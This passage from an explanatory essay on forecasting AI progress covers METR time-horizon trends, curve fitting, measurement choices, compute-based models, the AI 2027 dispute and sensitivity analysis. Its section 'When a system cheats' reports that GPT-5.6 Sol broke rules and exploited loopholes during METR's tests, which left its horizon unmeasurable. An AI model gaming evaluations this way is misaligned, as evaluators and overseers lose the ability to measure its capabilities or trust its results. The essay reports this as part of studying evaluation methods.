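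Cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and scores its predictions for the rest, doesn't solve the problem. If the points left out come from the same two years, all three curves in the example predict them almost equally well. If the true curve bends, using the straight line instead raises the average squared error only from 0.25 to 0.27, with errors measured in doublings. Over the following two years, the gap between those two curves grows to more than four doublings, or a factor of 20.

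Moss's comparison is even worse at distinguishing between trend shapes, because it leaves out individual results but keeps the same system's results on other tasks. Those other results already show how capable the system is, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction of the omitted result.

A better test is a hindcast, which fits the trend to systems released before a chosen date and compares the predictions with later measurements. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to horizons of up to 2,000 hours, includes one. According to the paper, this "cannot validate the future path", since a trend that has held so far can still change.

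METR's original forecast can be checked against a later measurement. It put the time horizon at 167 hours in mid-2029, with a doubling every 207 days, which implies about 2.6 hours in February 2026. The measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was more than four times as long. The 2024–2025 trend, which Kwa and colleagues also reported, reaches 167 hours around 2027 and has been closer so far. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one system and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

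The starting point also affects the forecast in this comparison. With the 207-day slope, extending the original line gives mid-2029, which assumes that the horizon will return to that line. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon with the same slope gives spring 2028, which assumes that the model's lead over the line will last. These assumptions correspond to the fixed line and the random walk in technology forecasts.

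Allowing for acceleration widens the range further. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR's Thomas Kwa discusses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which each doubling can be easier than the last. He says that changing how much easier each doubling gets can move the forecast date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating this parameter.

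### A ceiling that came too early

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. If the curve is right, growth began to slow on 6 June 2025, the curve's inflection point.

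Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours Ge and colleagues' curve because they chose it to minimise the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised the squared error in the horizon's logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

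Whether a trend is fitted to raw times or to their logarithms determines how much each system affects the fit. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes, so a prediction that is off by 10% adds about 260 to the sum of squared errors in minutes. Predicting 2 minutes for GPT-2, whose horizon was 2 seconds, adds only about 4, even though that prediction is 60 times too high. The raw-time fit therefore depends almost entirely on the latest systems, whose horizons happened to rise in roughly a straight line.

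Logarithms seem the better choice here, because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes, a range more than four hours wide. An error of that size is impossible for GPT-2, whose horizon is much shorter. Minimising the error in raw minutes gives the most weight to the measurements with the largest errors in minutes. That method might still make sense for someone who cares only about the next few systems, but it wastes most of the evidence about the trend's long-run shape.

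The fitted curve also implies a ceiling that can be checked against later results. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here falls around June 2025. METR's horizons for systems released around then were close to two hours, so the implied ceiling is roughly three to four hours.

By December 2025, METR had measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR later measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

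METR measured the last two on the newer suite, so their horizons aren't strictly comparable with the ceiling. But a change of tasks is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and even METR's lowest adjusted estimates for Opus 4.6, at just over five hours, are above the ceiling. These results are strong evidence against this curve. They don't rule out a higher plateau, because a forecaster could refit the logistic with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling.

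Ge and colleagues propose a second model, which multiplies one logistic curve for a system's basic ability by another for its training in step-by-step reasoning. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Telling the two forecasts apart would require reliable measurements of systems released after that date.

### How measurement choices change the horizon

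As AI systems approach the longest tasks in the suite, their measured horizons depend more on how analysts process the results. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. Alexander Barry of METR then tried other reasonable ways to analyse the results, and most lowered the estimates further. The table shows how four of these changes affect the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, and how much each would delay the forecast date of a 167-hour horizon if the doubling time stayed the same.

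| Choice | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Delay at 89 days per doubling | Delay at 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | – | – |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | 1 month | 3 months |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 2 months | 4 months |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min | 2 months | 5 months |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min | 3 months | 8 months |

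In the second row, the system's horizon gets shorter even though it is credited with more successes. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and a logistic curve gives such failures an extremely low probability unless it slopes gently. A gentler slope also predicts more success on very long tasks. Removing the easy failures therefore makes the curve steeper and shortens the task length at which it crosses 50%. Barry's other curve shapes reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised some 80% horizons by as much as 100%.

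Developers could have trained their systems on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not. Nearly all of the difference came from a few long research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Barry therefore thinks the drop mainly shows how much a small number of tasks can affect the result.

Errors in the task lengths tend to raise the measured horizons of the best systems. About 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated, so a system that completes them seems able to do longer tasks than it can. Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the lengths and extrapolating back to zero noise. He found that correcting for it would probably lower Opus 4.6's horizon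 by 25–40%, but stressed that the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

Measured human times are most lacking for the long tasks that matter most to the forecast. METR has them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and uses estimates for the rest. Even so, Barry considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. The selection often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and most of his alternative results lie within that range.

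None of the changes in the table delays the date by more than eight months, whereas the forecasts from the two main windows are 15 months apart. But the table holds the doubling time fixed, and corrections that mainly affect the newest systems also lengthen it. In a rough calculation from two systems, growth from GPT-4o's 9 minutes in May 2024 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours implies a doubling time of about 101 days. Using 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 raises the doubling time by 13%, to 114 days. Starting from GPT-2 in 2019, the same correction raises it by only 5%. The short window is therefore more sensitive to these choices, and it also contains fewer systems.

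### When a system cheats

How evaluators score cheating can matter far more than the choice of curve. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the system breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

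Under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours, roughly the same as Opus 4.6's. R&D World reports that the horizon exceeded 270 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as successes. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours. The interval was wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed much of the data on the longest tasks.

Reaching a working month would take 3.9 doublings from the first estimate and 1.2 from the 71-hour estimate, while the estimate above 270 hours already exceeds it. At 89 days per doubling, the forecast wait could be 11 months, 4 months or zero. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible way to judge what a system can do without cheating, but it may understate what the system could do if it tried the tasks properly.

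### Whether a doubling always means the same thing

Extrapolating the horizon requires assuming that successive doublings are comparable. METR builds this assumption into its logistic curve, in which a task's difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by allowing the relationship between that logarithm and difficulty to curve.

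They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI systems, so a small improvement can carry a system from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase but takes a much larger improvement. The change mainly affects systems of the GPT-4 era, and it moves some of their horizons outside METR's original 95% intervals.

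To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out whole families of related tasks and predicted the results. Both of their new models scored better than a version of METR's method on every measure they reported. This is good evidence for the flat stretch, but the omitted tasks were similar in length to those used in the fit. Like other cross-validation, the test therefore can't show how difficulty changes outside the range of the data, which here means beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks.

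The researchers' work casts doubt on the conversion from ability to hours, but they don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to human time, and the results almost exactly matched METR's trend after rescaling.

That conversion affects the forecast of when AI systems will complete tasks that take a working month (167 hours). Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings, about the same as going from 12 to 167 hours. If difficulty is as flat over the longer range as it is over the shorter one, AI systems could cross it after a small improvement, but if difficulty rises unusually steeply, crossing it could take far longer than either trend suggests. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same relationship as the current ones.

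### How well the exponential holds up

METR argues that errors in individual horizons hardly affect a trend this long. The horizon doubled more than 14 times between GPT-2's 2 seconds and Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and halving the last figure would remove only one doubling. Kwa and colleagues also found nearly the same doubling time for 80% horizons, 204 days compared with 207. Success rates rose about as fast on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear feedback or limited resources, as on tidier ones. METR rejects the logistic curve because it sees no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data would produce "wildly different asymptotes".

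This is a strong defence of the claim that horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but it gives much less support to a particular date for reaching a given horizon. In his January 2026 note, Kwa stood by his view that horizons double every six to seven months and will reach a working month by 2030, but the trend since 2024 in METR's newer data is more than twice as fast. The lack of visible slowing so far is also only weak evidence against a slowdown that starts later.

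A forecast about work in general also depends on the level of the time horizon, which differs between fields. METR's follow-up research found similar growth in other fields, but horizons for tasks that require using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. At the same growth rate, visual computer tasks would reach any given horizon 3.0 to 3.8 years later than software tasks if the doubling time were 207 days, or 1.3 to 1.6 years later if it were 89 days.

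The length of the horizon also depends on which people's completion times are used. On a few issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the success of AI systems was consistent with the contractors' times. A horizon measured against the maintainers' times would therefore be much shorter.

Newer measurements have not settled which trend is right. METR (2026) reported in February that the best systems could complete almost all of its expanded task suite and that it needed longer tasks. METR now marks horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on its tracker, and as of early September it had added no system since Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. It had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, among others. A horizon of one working month is 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours, so forecasts of when AI will reach it now depend on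 growth that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure.

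## What could speed up or slow the AI trend

When several curves fit the past equally well, a forecaster can ask what has been driving the trend and whether that will continue. If time horizons have grown because developers used ever more computing power, the forecast depends on how fast computing power will grow. If AI systems are starting to do the research that improves AI, the trend could speed up. The forecaster still has to make assumptions, but about causes, which people can check against budgets and experiments.

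### A model driven by computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, explain the growth of time horizons with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is the computation used to train a system, and A is the efficiency of its algorithms. The product A × C is effective compute, which an unknown function F converts into a time horizon. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve, which rises with E, the computation that developers use for experiments. If β is positive, each further percentage improvement takes more experiments than the one before.

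Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run algorithms grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's total research compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's horizons and its total research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ was constant too. Growth in the horizon is then proportional to growth in compute. If compute doubles half as often, the horizon's doubling time rises from 7 months to 14.

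Two steady trends can't show that one causes the other. Staff numbers and budgets also grew over those years, and any steadily growing input would have a constant ratio to the horizon. The causal claim therefore comes from the equations. Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of it on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share algorithms but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, a graph of log horizon against log compute should therefore be a straight line with the same slope in both families.

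The researchers estimated most of the horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. They also measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points. Adjusting for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data raised this to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 if algorithms don't change.

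That is reasonable support for the first equation over about four powers of ten in compute. It can't test the second equation, because the algorithms in each family were fixed. The points also level off somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive.

### What a slowdown would do

OpenAI's spending forecasts, reported in September 2025, imply that its compute will grow at about the past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Whitfill and colleagues put this path into their model and assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue. In the model, AI systems reach a horizon of one working month at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, they reach the same horizon seven years later than on the old trend.

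A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the doublings they need come after it. If the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14, a target four doublings past the slowdown comes 28 months late, and one eight doublings past it comes 56 months late. The 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon that it needs at least two more doublings at the slower rate to reach the same length.

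Allowing γ to fall as compute grows makes the delays longer still. This concave curve fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than the straight line, accounting for 97% of the variation instead of 95%. But it predicted a seven-year delay in reaching a 50% horizon of one working week, compared with two years for the straight line.

The projection also depends on plans that OpenAI can revise. If the slowdown halves growth, each year it is postponed brings later milestones forward by one year, because a year at the old rate produces as much growth as two slower years. Postponing the slowdown from 2028 to 2030, for example, would move a milestone from 2033 to 2031, while spending cuts would delay milestones. The researchers released a web app that calculates the horizon over time from any projection of compute, so forecasters can update the results when plans change.

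OpenAI's horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, but recent growth in horizons is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality between the two. METR's 89-day doubling time for systems since 2024 multiplies the horizon by about 17 a year, so if proportionality held, research compute should also have grown about 17-fold a year. Epoch estimates that compute for the largest training runs grew only 3.6- to 5-fold a year. Experimental compute may have grown faster than that, and the 89-day figure comes from few systems, but the gap is large.

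AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the faster trend since 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group, notes that companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2024. In this training, a system practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It began as a small part of training compute, so companies could increase it very quickly, but they can't keep doing so once it makes up most of the total. If he is right, the trend will fall back towards the older one even before budget growth slows.

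The compute model assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This rules out an acceleration through software alone, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and consider the model accurate only until such an acceleration begins. They also tried adding researchers as an input, and found that halving the growth of compute would then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But that check used the growth of OpenAI's human staff, so it leaves out the AI labour that could cause the acceleration.

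### Doublings that get shorter

Some forecasters expect the trend to speed up. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. The project used a timelines model to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task a company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth and to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

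If the first doubling takes T months, the second takes 0.9T and the third 0.81T. The time needed for n doublings is

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches 10T, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

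| Doublings | Horizon multiplied by | Time if every doubling takes 4 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 20 months | 16 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | 80 months | 35 months |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 120 months | 38 months |
| Infinitely many | – | never | 40 months |

The limit depends only on how long the first doubling takes and how quickly later doublings shorten, not on the starting horizon. A system that starts at 15 nanoseconds would reach 15 minutes after about 39 months and an infinite horizon less than a month later. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the limit would be 80 months, and at 15% it would be 27.

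### The dispute over AI 2027

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. He pointed out that the original version treated the 10% figure as certain, although few inputs affected the forecast more. He also objected that cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds hardly changed the forecast. He then fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data almost equally well. By 2030, one curve became infinite, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months.

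He then ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The median curves also matched METR's past horizons poorly, and a graph that the team had circulated as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model.

Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, answering for the team, agreed that they should have labelled the graph more clearly. They also traced the backward-running problem to a coding mistake. The model assumed that AI already made research 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway between these points, the code used the geometric mean of the two multipliers, which is 3.1. Lifland had intended to use the geometric mean of the gains above 1 (0.1 and 7.5), which gives a multiplier of 1.9. When the model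 was run backwards, this mistake pushed the multiplier below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

Correcting this mistake alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Together with other corrections, many prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved Lifland's median in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. With the code fixed, the superexponential curve matched past horizons much better, but Lifland attributed this largely to luck, because the team had not checked the curve against them before publishing.

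The team replied to the point about the starting horizon that the ease of a doubling should depend on how capable AI systems already are. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling too. In the 40-month example, a system at 15 nanoseconds would need more than 14 years for its next doubling, not four months. This answers the objection to the curve's shape, but it requires the forecaster to know how far along the curve AI systems are today.

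The forecasters kept the assumption of superexponential growth and said they should have given it more than their original 45% weight. Their main argument is that a system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. They also argue that very long tasks mostly require the same general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should take less new ability than doubling it from one minute to two.

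Titotal doubted that longer tasks get easier for AI in this way, because developers have far fewer examples of year-long projects to train on than of short ones. The model also implied that a system would go from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, and he asked what could cause this when compute and data would hardly change in that time.

If AI is going to surpass people at every length of task, the argument from infinite horizons is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but not to expect it now or at a rate of 10% per doubling. Growth could stay close to exponential for years and then accelerate sharply. Lifland guessed that the effect would become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months, and he thought the formula was too aggressive at shorter horizons.

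### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its model with one that represents the causes of progress in more detail. In the new model, more computing power and better algorithms increase effective compute, which determines how much coding AI can automate. That automation lets researchers run more experiments, and AI systems also gain "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Both lead to further improvements in algorithms.

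According to AI Futures Project, the new model forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. At Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027, in the old model's superexponential case, to December 2031. The group's rough breakdown of those five years is:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Updated inputs, mostly for how the horizon grows | 1 year |
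| Less speed-up from AI before it automates coding fully | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

Most of the delay comes from changes to the model's structure, which the forecasters say shifted their views more than new data did.

The forecast for an "automated coder", an AI system that can replace a company's whole coding staff, depends most on three inputs: the present doubling time of the horizon, how much easier each doubling gets, and the horizon needed to automate coding. Kokotajlo's settings gave a median of 2029. Switching to purely exponential growth moved the median to 2034, but also using the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

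The required horizon is also largely a guess. METR's Thomas Kwa considered both 3 years and 125 years far more than necessary, and Kokotajlo agreed about 125 years. Going from 3 years to 125 takes 5.4 doublings, which adds almost two years to the forecast if each doubling takes four months and more than three years if each takes seven.

What happens after coding is automated depends mostly on how fast research taste improves. With Lifland's median settings, better taste alone does not sustain acceleration, because each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, though, the doublings get shorter.

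The forecasters adjust the model's output. In December Lifland set his median about a year and a half later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). One reason was the switch to METR's newer task suite, on which horizons have grown faster.

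*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier. It adds forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their work, so the forecasters rely less on the horizon. Kokotajlo had written in December that he would rather extrapolate measured speed-ups than horizons if good data existed.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be to cause a self-sustaining acceleration. They mean progress that keeps speeding up even if compute and human labour stop growing. In simplified notation, their basic condition is

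R = a + b × c > 1

Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. That directly changes the pace of further improvement by a%, and it makes AI systems b% more capable. Each 1% gain in capability then raises the pace of improvement by c%. If a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 1, then R, which equals a + bc, is 0.9, and progress gradually slows unless other inputs grow. If c is 1.4 instead, R is 1.1, and progress accelerates even if other inputs don't grow.

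Even if AI does all the research, progress can slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if experiments run short of compute or data. Machines able to design better machines would therefore not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that they unquestionably would.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In a rough calibration, they estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest an increase of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over 15 points, 9% per point compounds to a 3.6-fold gain in productivity, and 15% to an 8.1-fold gain.

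The 9% could be too high, because a METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. But the researchers also see evidence that the figure has been rising. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in METR's July 2026 note on the project, *Economics of recursive self-improvement*, and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed yet, and is of little use for predicting next year.

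Feedback below the threshold could still speed up the trend. Adding it to the compute model replaces β with 1 − R, so the growth rate of algorithms becomes proportional to the growth rate of compute divided by 1 − R. If R rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the same growth in compute eventually doubles the rate of algorithmic progress. But a slowdown in compute would still slow algorithmic progress in proportion. Progress can accelerate without more compute only when R reaches 1.

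AI companies' own measurements show a large change in how people work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a move from staff writing all the code to agents writing and editing entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites company figures showing that Claude models write 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before its coding agent's preview release, and that each person produces eight times as much code.

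Growth in code output probably overstates growth in research productivity considerably. If the two were equal, an eightfold gain over 15 index points would be 15% per point, right at the threshold. But if coding takes 40% of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast while nothing else changes, the whole project becomes only about 1.5 times as fast. Some of the extra code may also be work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

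In a blog post, the developer Simon Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of its researchers' spending on coding agents. He reads the median researcher's spending as close to zero in February 2026 and roughly $600 a day by late August. Most of the increase came after late July, when he guesses that staff gained access to a new model. The chart shows that researchers find the agents worth using. But spending is an input to research, so it doesn't show how much faster algorithms are improving, and it can rise because a model costs more.

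METR has tried to measure that more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 steps, contributors made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models the same task with budgets of up to $10,000, which would buy about a 4% improvement at the human rate.

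AI agents had so far made only small contributions to the speedrun. This is more direct evidence against strong feedback than code output is for it, because the speedrun measures training speed, and faster training is a real algorithmic gain. However, METR started the agents from a version that people had already optimised heavily, and a small contest may not represent research inside a large company.

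The horizon trend can't yet show how strong the feedback is, because compute, staff and AI assistance have all grown together. A slowdown in compute growth around 2028 would help separate their effects. If horizon growth slowed about as much as compute growth, compute would look like the main driver. If horizon growth held steady or accelerated, that would be much better evidence of strong feedback than any measurement so far.

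## Measuring and reporting dependence on assumptions

A forecaster who can't yet tell what is driving a trend can still use sensitivity analysis to measure how much each assumption affects the forecast. The simplest method changes one input at a time. More demanding methods also measure the effects of interactions between inputs and of the choice of model.

### Changing one input at a time

In the compute forecasts, the wait for human-level AI is the gap in effective compute divided by its yearly growth, with both measured in powers of ten. Suppose a forecaster puts the gap at 12 with a standard deviation of 3, and growth at 0.8 a year (about 6.3-fold) with a standard deviation of 0.15. The central wait is 12/0.8, or 15 years. Moving each input one standard deviation either way, while keeping the other at its central value, gives:

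| Input changed | Wait at the low value | Wait at the high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (9 or 15) | 11.3 years | 18.8 years | 7.5 years |
| Growth (0.65 or 0.95) | 18.5 years | 12.6 years | 5.8 years |

Anyone can check such a table, but its results depend on how far the analyst moves each input. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, states that modest changes in the biological estimates can move Cotra's forecast by decades. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, moving the date by ten years takes an almost 10,000-fold change in the compute requirement, which is modest only compared with the enormous range of the anchors.

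Changing one input at a time can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose human-level AI needs both enough computation and enough training data, and forecasters expect each to be available in 15 years. If only one arrives five years sooner, the forecast date stays the same because the other is still missing. A table that changes one input at a time would show no effect from either, although changing both would make the date five years earlier.

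### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol developed in the early 1990s, let all the inputs vary at once. For an output Y and an input X, the index is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

To calculate S, the forecaster holds X at one value, averages Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for the other values X might take. S is the variance of these averages as a share of the total variance of Y.

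For the wait in the example, a first-order approximation needs only the slopes. Each extra power of ten in the gap adds 1/0.8, or 1.25 years, so a standard deviation of 3 contributes 3.75 years. The wait changes by 12/0.8², or 18.75 years, per unit of growth, so a standard deviation of 0.15 contributes 2.81 years. If the inputs are independent, their variances add:

3.75² + 2.81² = 14.1 + 7.9 = 22.0

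The gap therefore accounts for about 64% of the variance and growth for about 36%. The standard deviation of the wait is 4.7 years, the square root of 22.0. Learning the exact gap would cut it to about 2.8 years, while learning the exact growth rate would cut it to about 3.75 years, so research on the gap would reduce the uncertainty more.

The approximation leaves out interaction. Slow growth adds more years when the gap is large, so part of the variance comes from the two inputs acting together. If growth follows a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the exact shares are 62.6% for the gap, 35.2% for growth and 2.2% for their interaction. In the example with computation and data, the interaction's share would be about 15% if the two dates were independent and normally distributed with the same mean and spread.

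Treating the gap and growth as independent is an assumption. Someone who thinks AI is harder than it looks may expect both a larger gap and slower growth. If the correlation between them is −0.5, the standard deviation of the wait rises from 4.7 to 5.7 years, and the 64% and 36% are no longer separate contributions.

An input that the forecaster fixes at one value scores zero, however uncertain it is. If growth is fixed at 0.8, E[Y | X] for growth has only one possible value, so its variance is zero and the gap appears to account for all the uncertainty. The standard deviation of the wait also drops to 3.75 years, which makes the forecast look more precise. Cotra's best-guess forecast used a single path for algorithmic progress, so this analysis would have given a score of zero to the assumption that turned out to be most wrong.

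Fixing an input can change a published probability more than the input's share of the variance suggests. If the gap and growth are both normally distributed, the chance of waiting less than 10 years is 12%, and the chance of waiting more than 20 years is 17%. Fixing growth at 0.8 lowers both to 9%. This nearly halves the chance of a long wait, although growth supplies only about a third of the variance. Forecasters should therefore test how fixing an input affects the probability they intend to publish, as well as the variance of the forecast date.

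### Running every defensible combination

Variance-based indices need a probability distribution for every input, and forecasters rarely have one for choices such as which AI systems to include in a trend. To build a specification curve, which doesn't need these distributions, the analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the forecast with every combination, and plots the results from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each result marked underneath.

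The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed the method to test whether published findings depended on unreported choices. In one demonstration, they re-examined a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. Most of the estimates were in the claimed direction, but few were statistically significant.

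Reporting only the best result from a search through many models can be very misleading. Draper describes a 1991 experiment in which J. L. Adams tried 114 regression strategies on simulated data whose predictors had no relation to the outcome. The p-value for the overall fit should have averaged 0.5, but it averaged below 0.01 for every strategy that selected its predictors automatically, and well below 0.001 for the most opportunistic one. Some of the worst strategies resembled standard textbook advice, which Draper found disquieting.

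The method can be applied on a small scale to forecasting when AI will reach a time horizon of one working month. The table shows how many years this would take under each combination of three estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in February 2026 and five doubling times.

| Doubling time | Starting from 12 h | From 7 h 11 min | From 5 h 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 143 days | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
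| 172 days | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 196 days | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 207 days | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The median is 2.0 years, and the choice of doubling time matters more than the choice of starting horizon. Seven of the 15 waits (47%) are shorter than two years, but that share is not the probability of a wait that short. The 196-day and 207-day estimates rely on much of the same data, and removing the 196-day row raises the share to 7 out of 12, or 58%, without any new evidence about AI. All 15 forecasts also assume a constant doubling time, so adding more combinations of this kind would not show what happens if the doubling time changed.

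### Averaging rival models

Analysts can average the forecasts of rival models, as Draper did for the space shuttle's seals. He gave six models equal weights at first, then adjusted each weight according to how probable the model made the earlier flight data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The three simplest models that included temperature ended up with 28–30% of the weight each, two more complicated ones with about 6% each, and the model with no temperature effect with 0.5%.

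Averaging also shows how much the choice of model matters, because

Var(Y) = average variance within the models + variance between the models' averages

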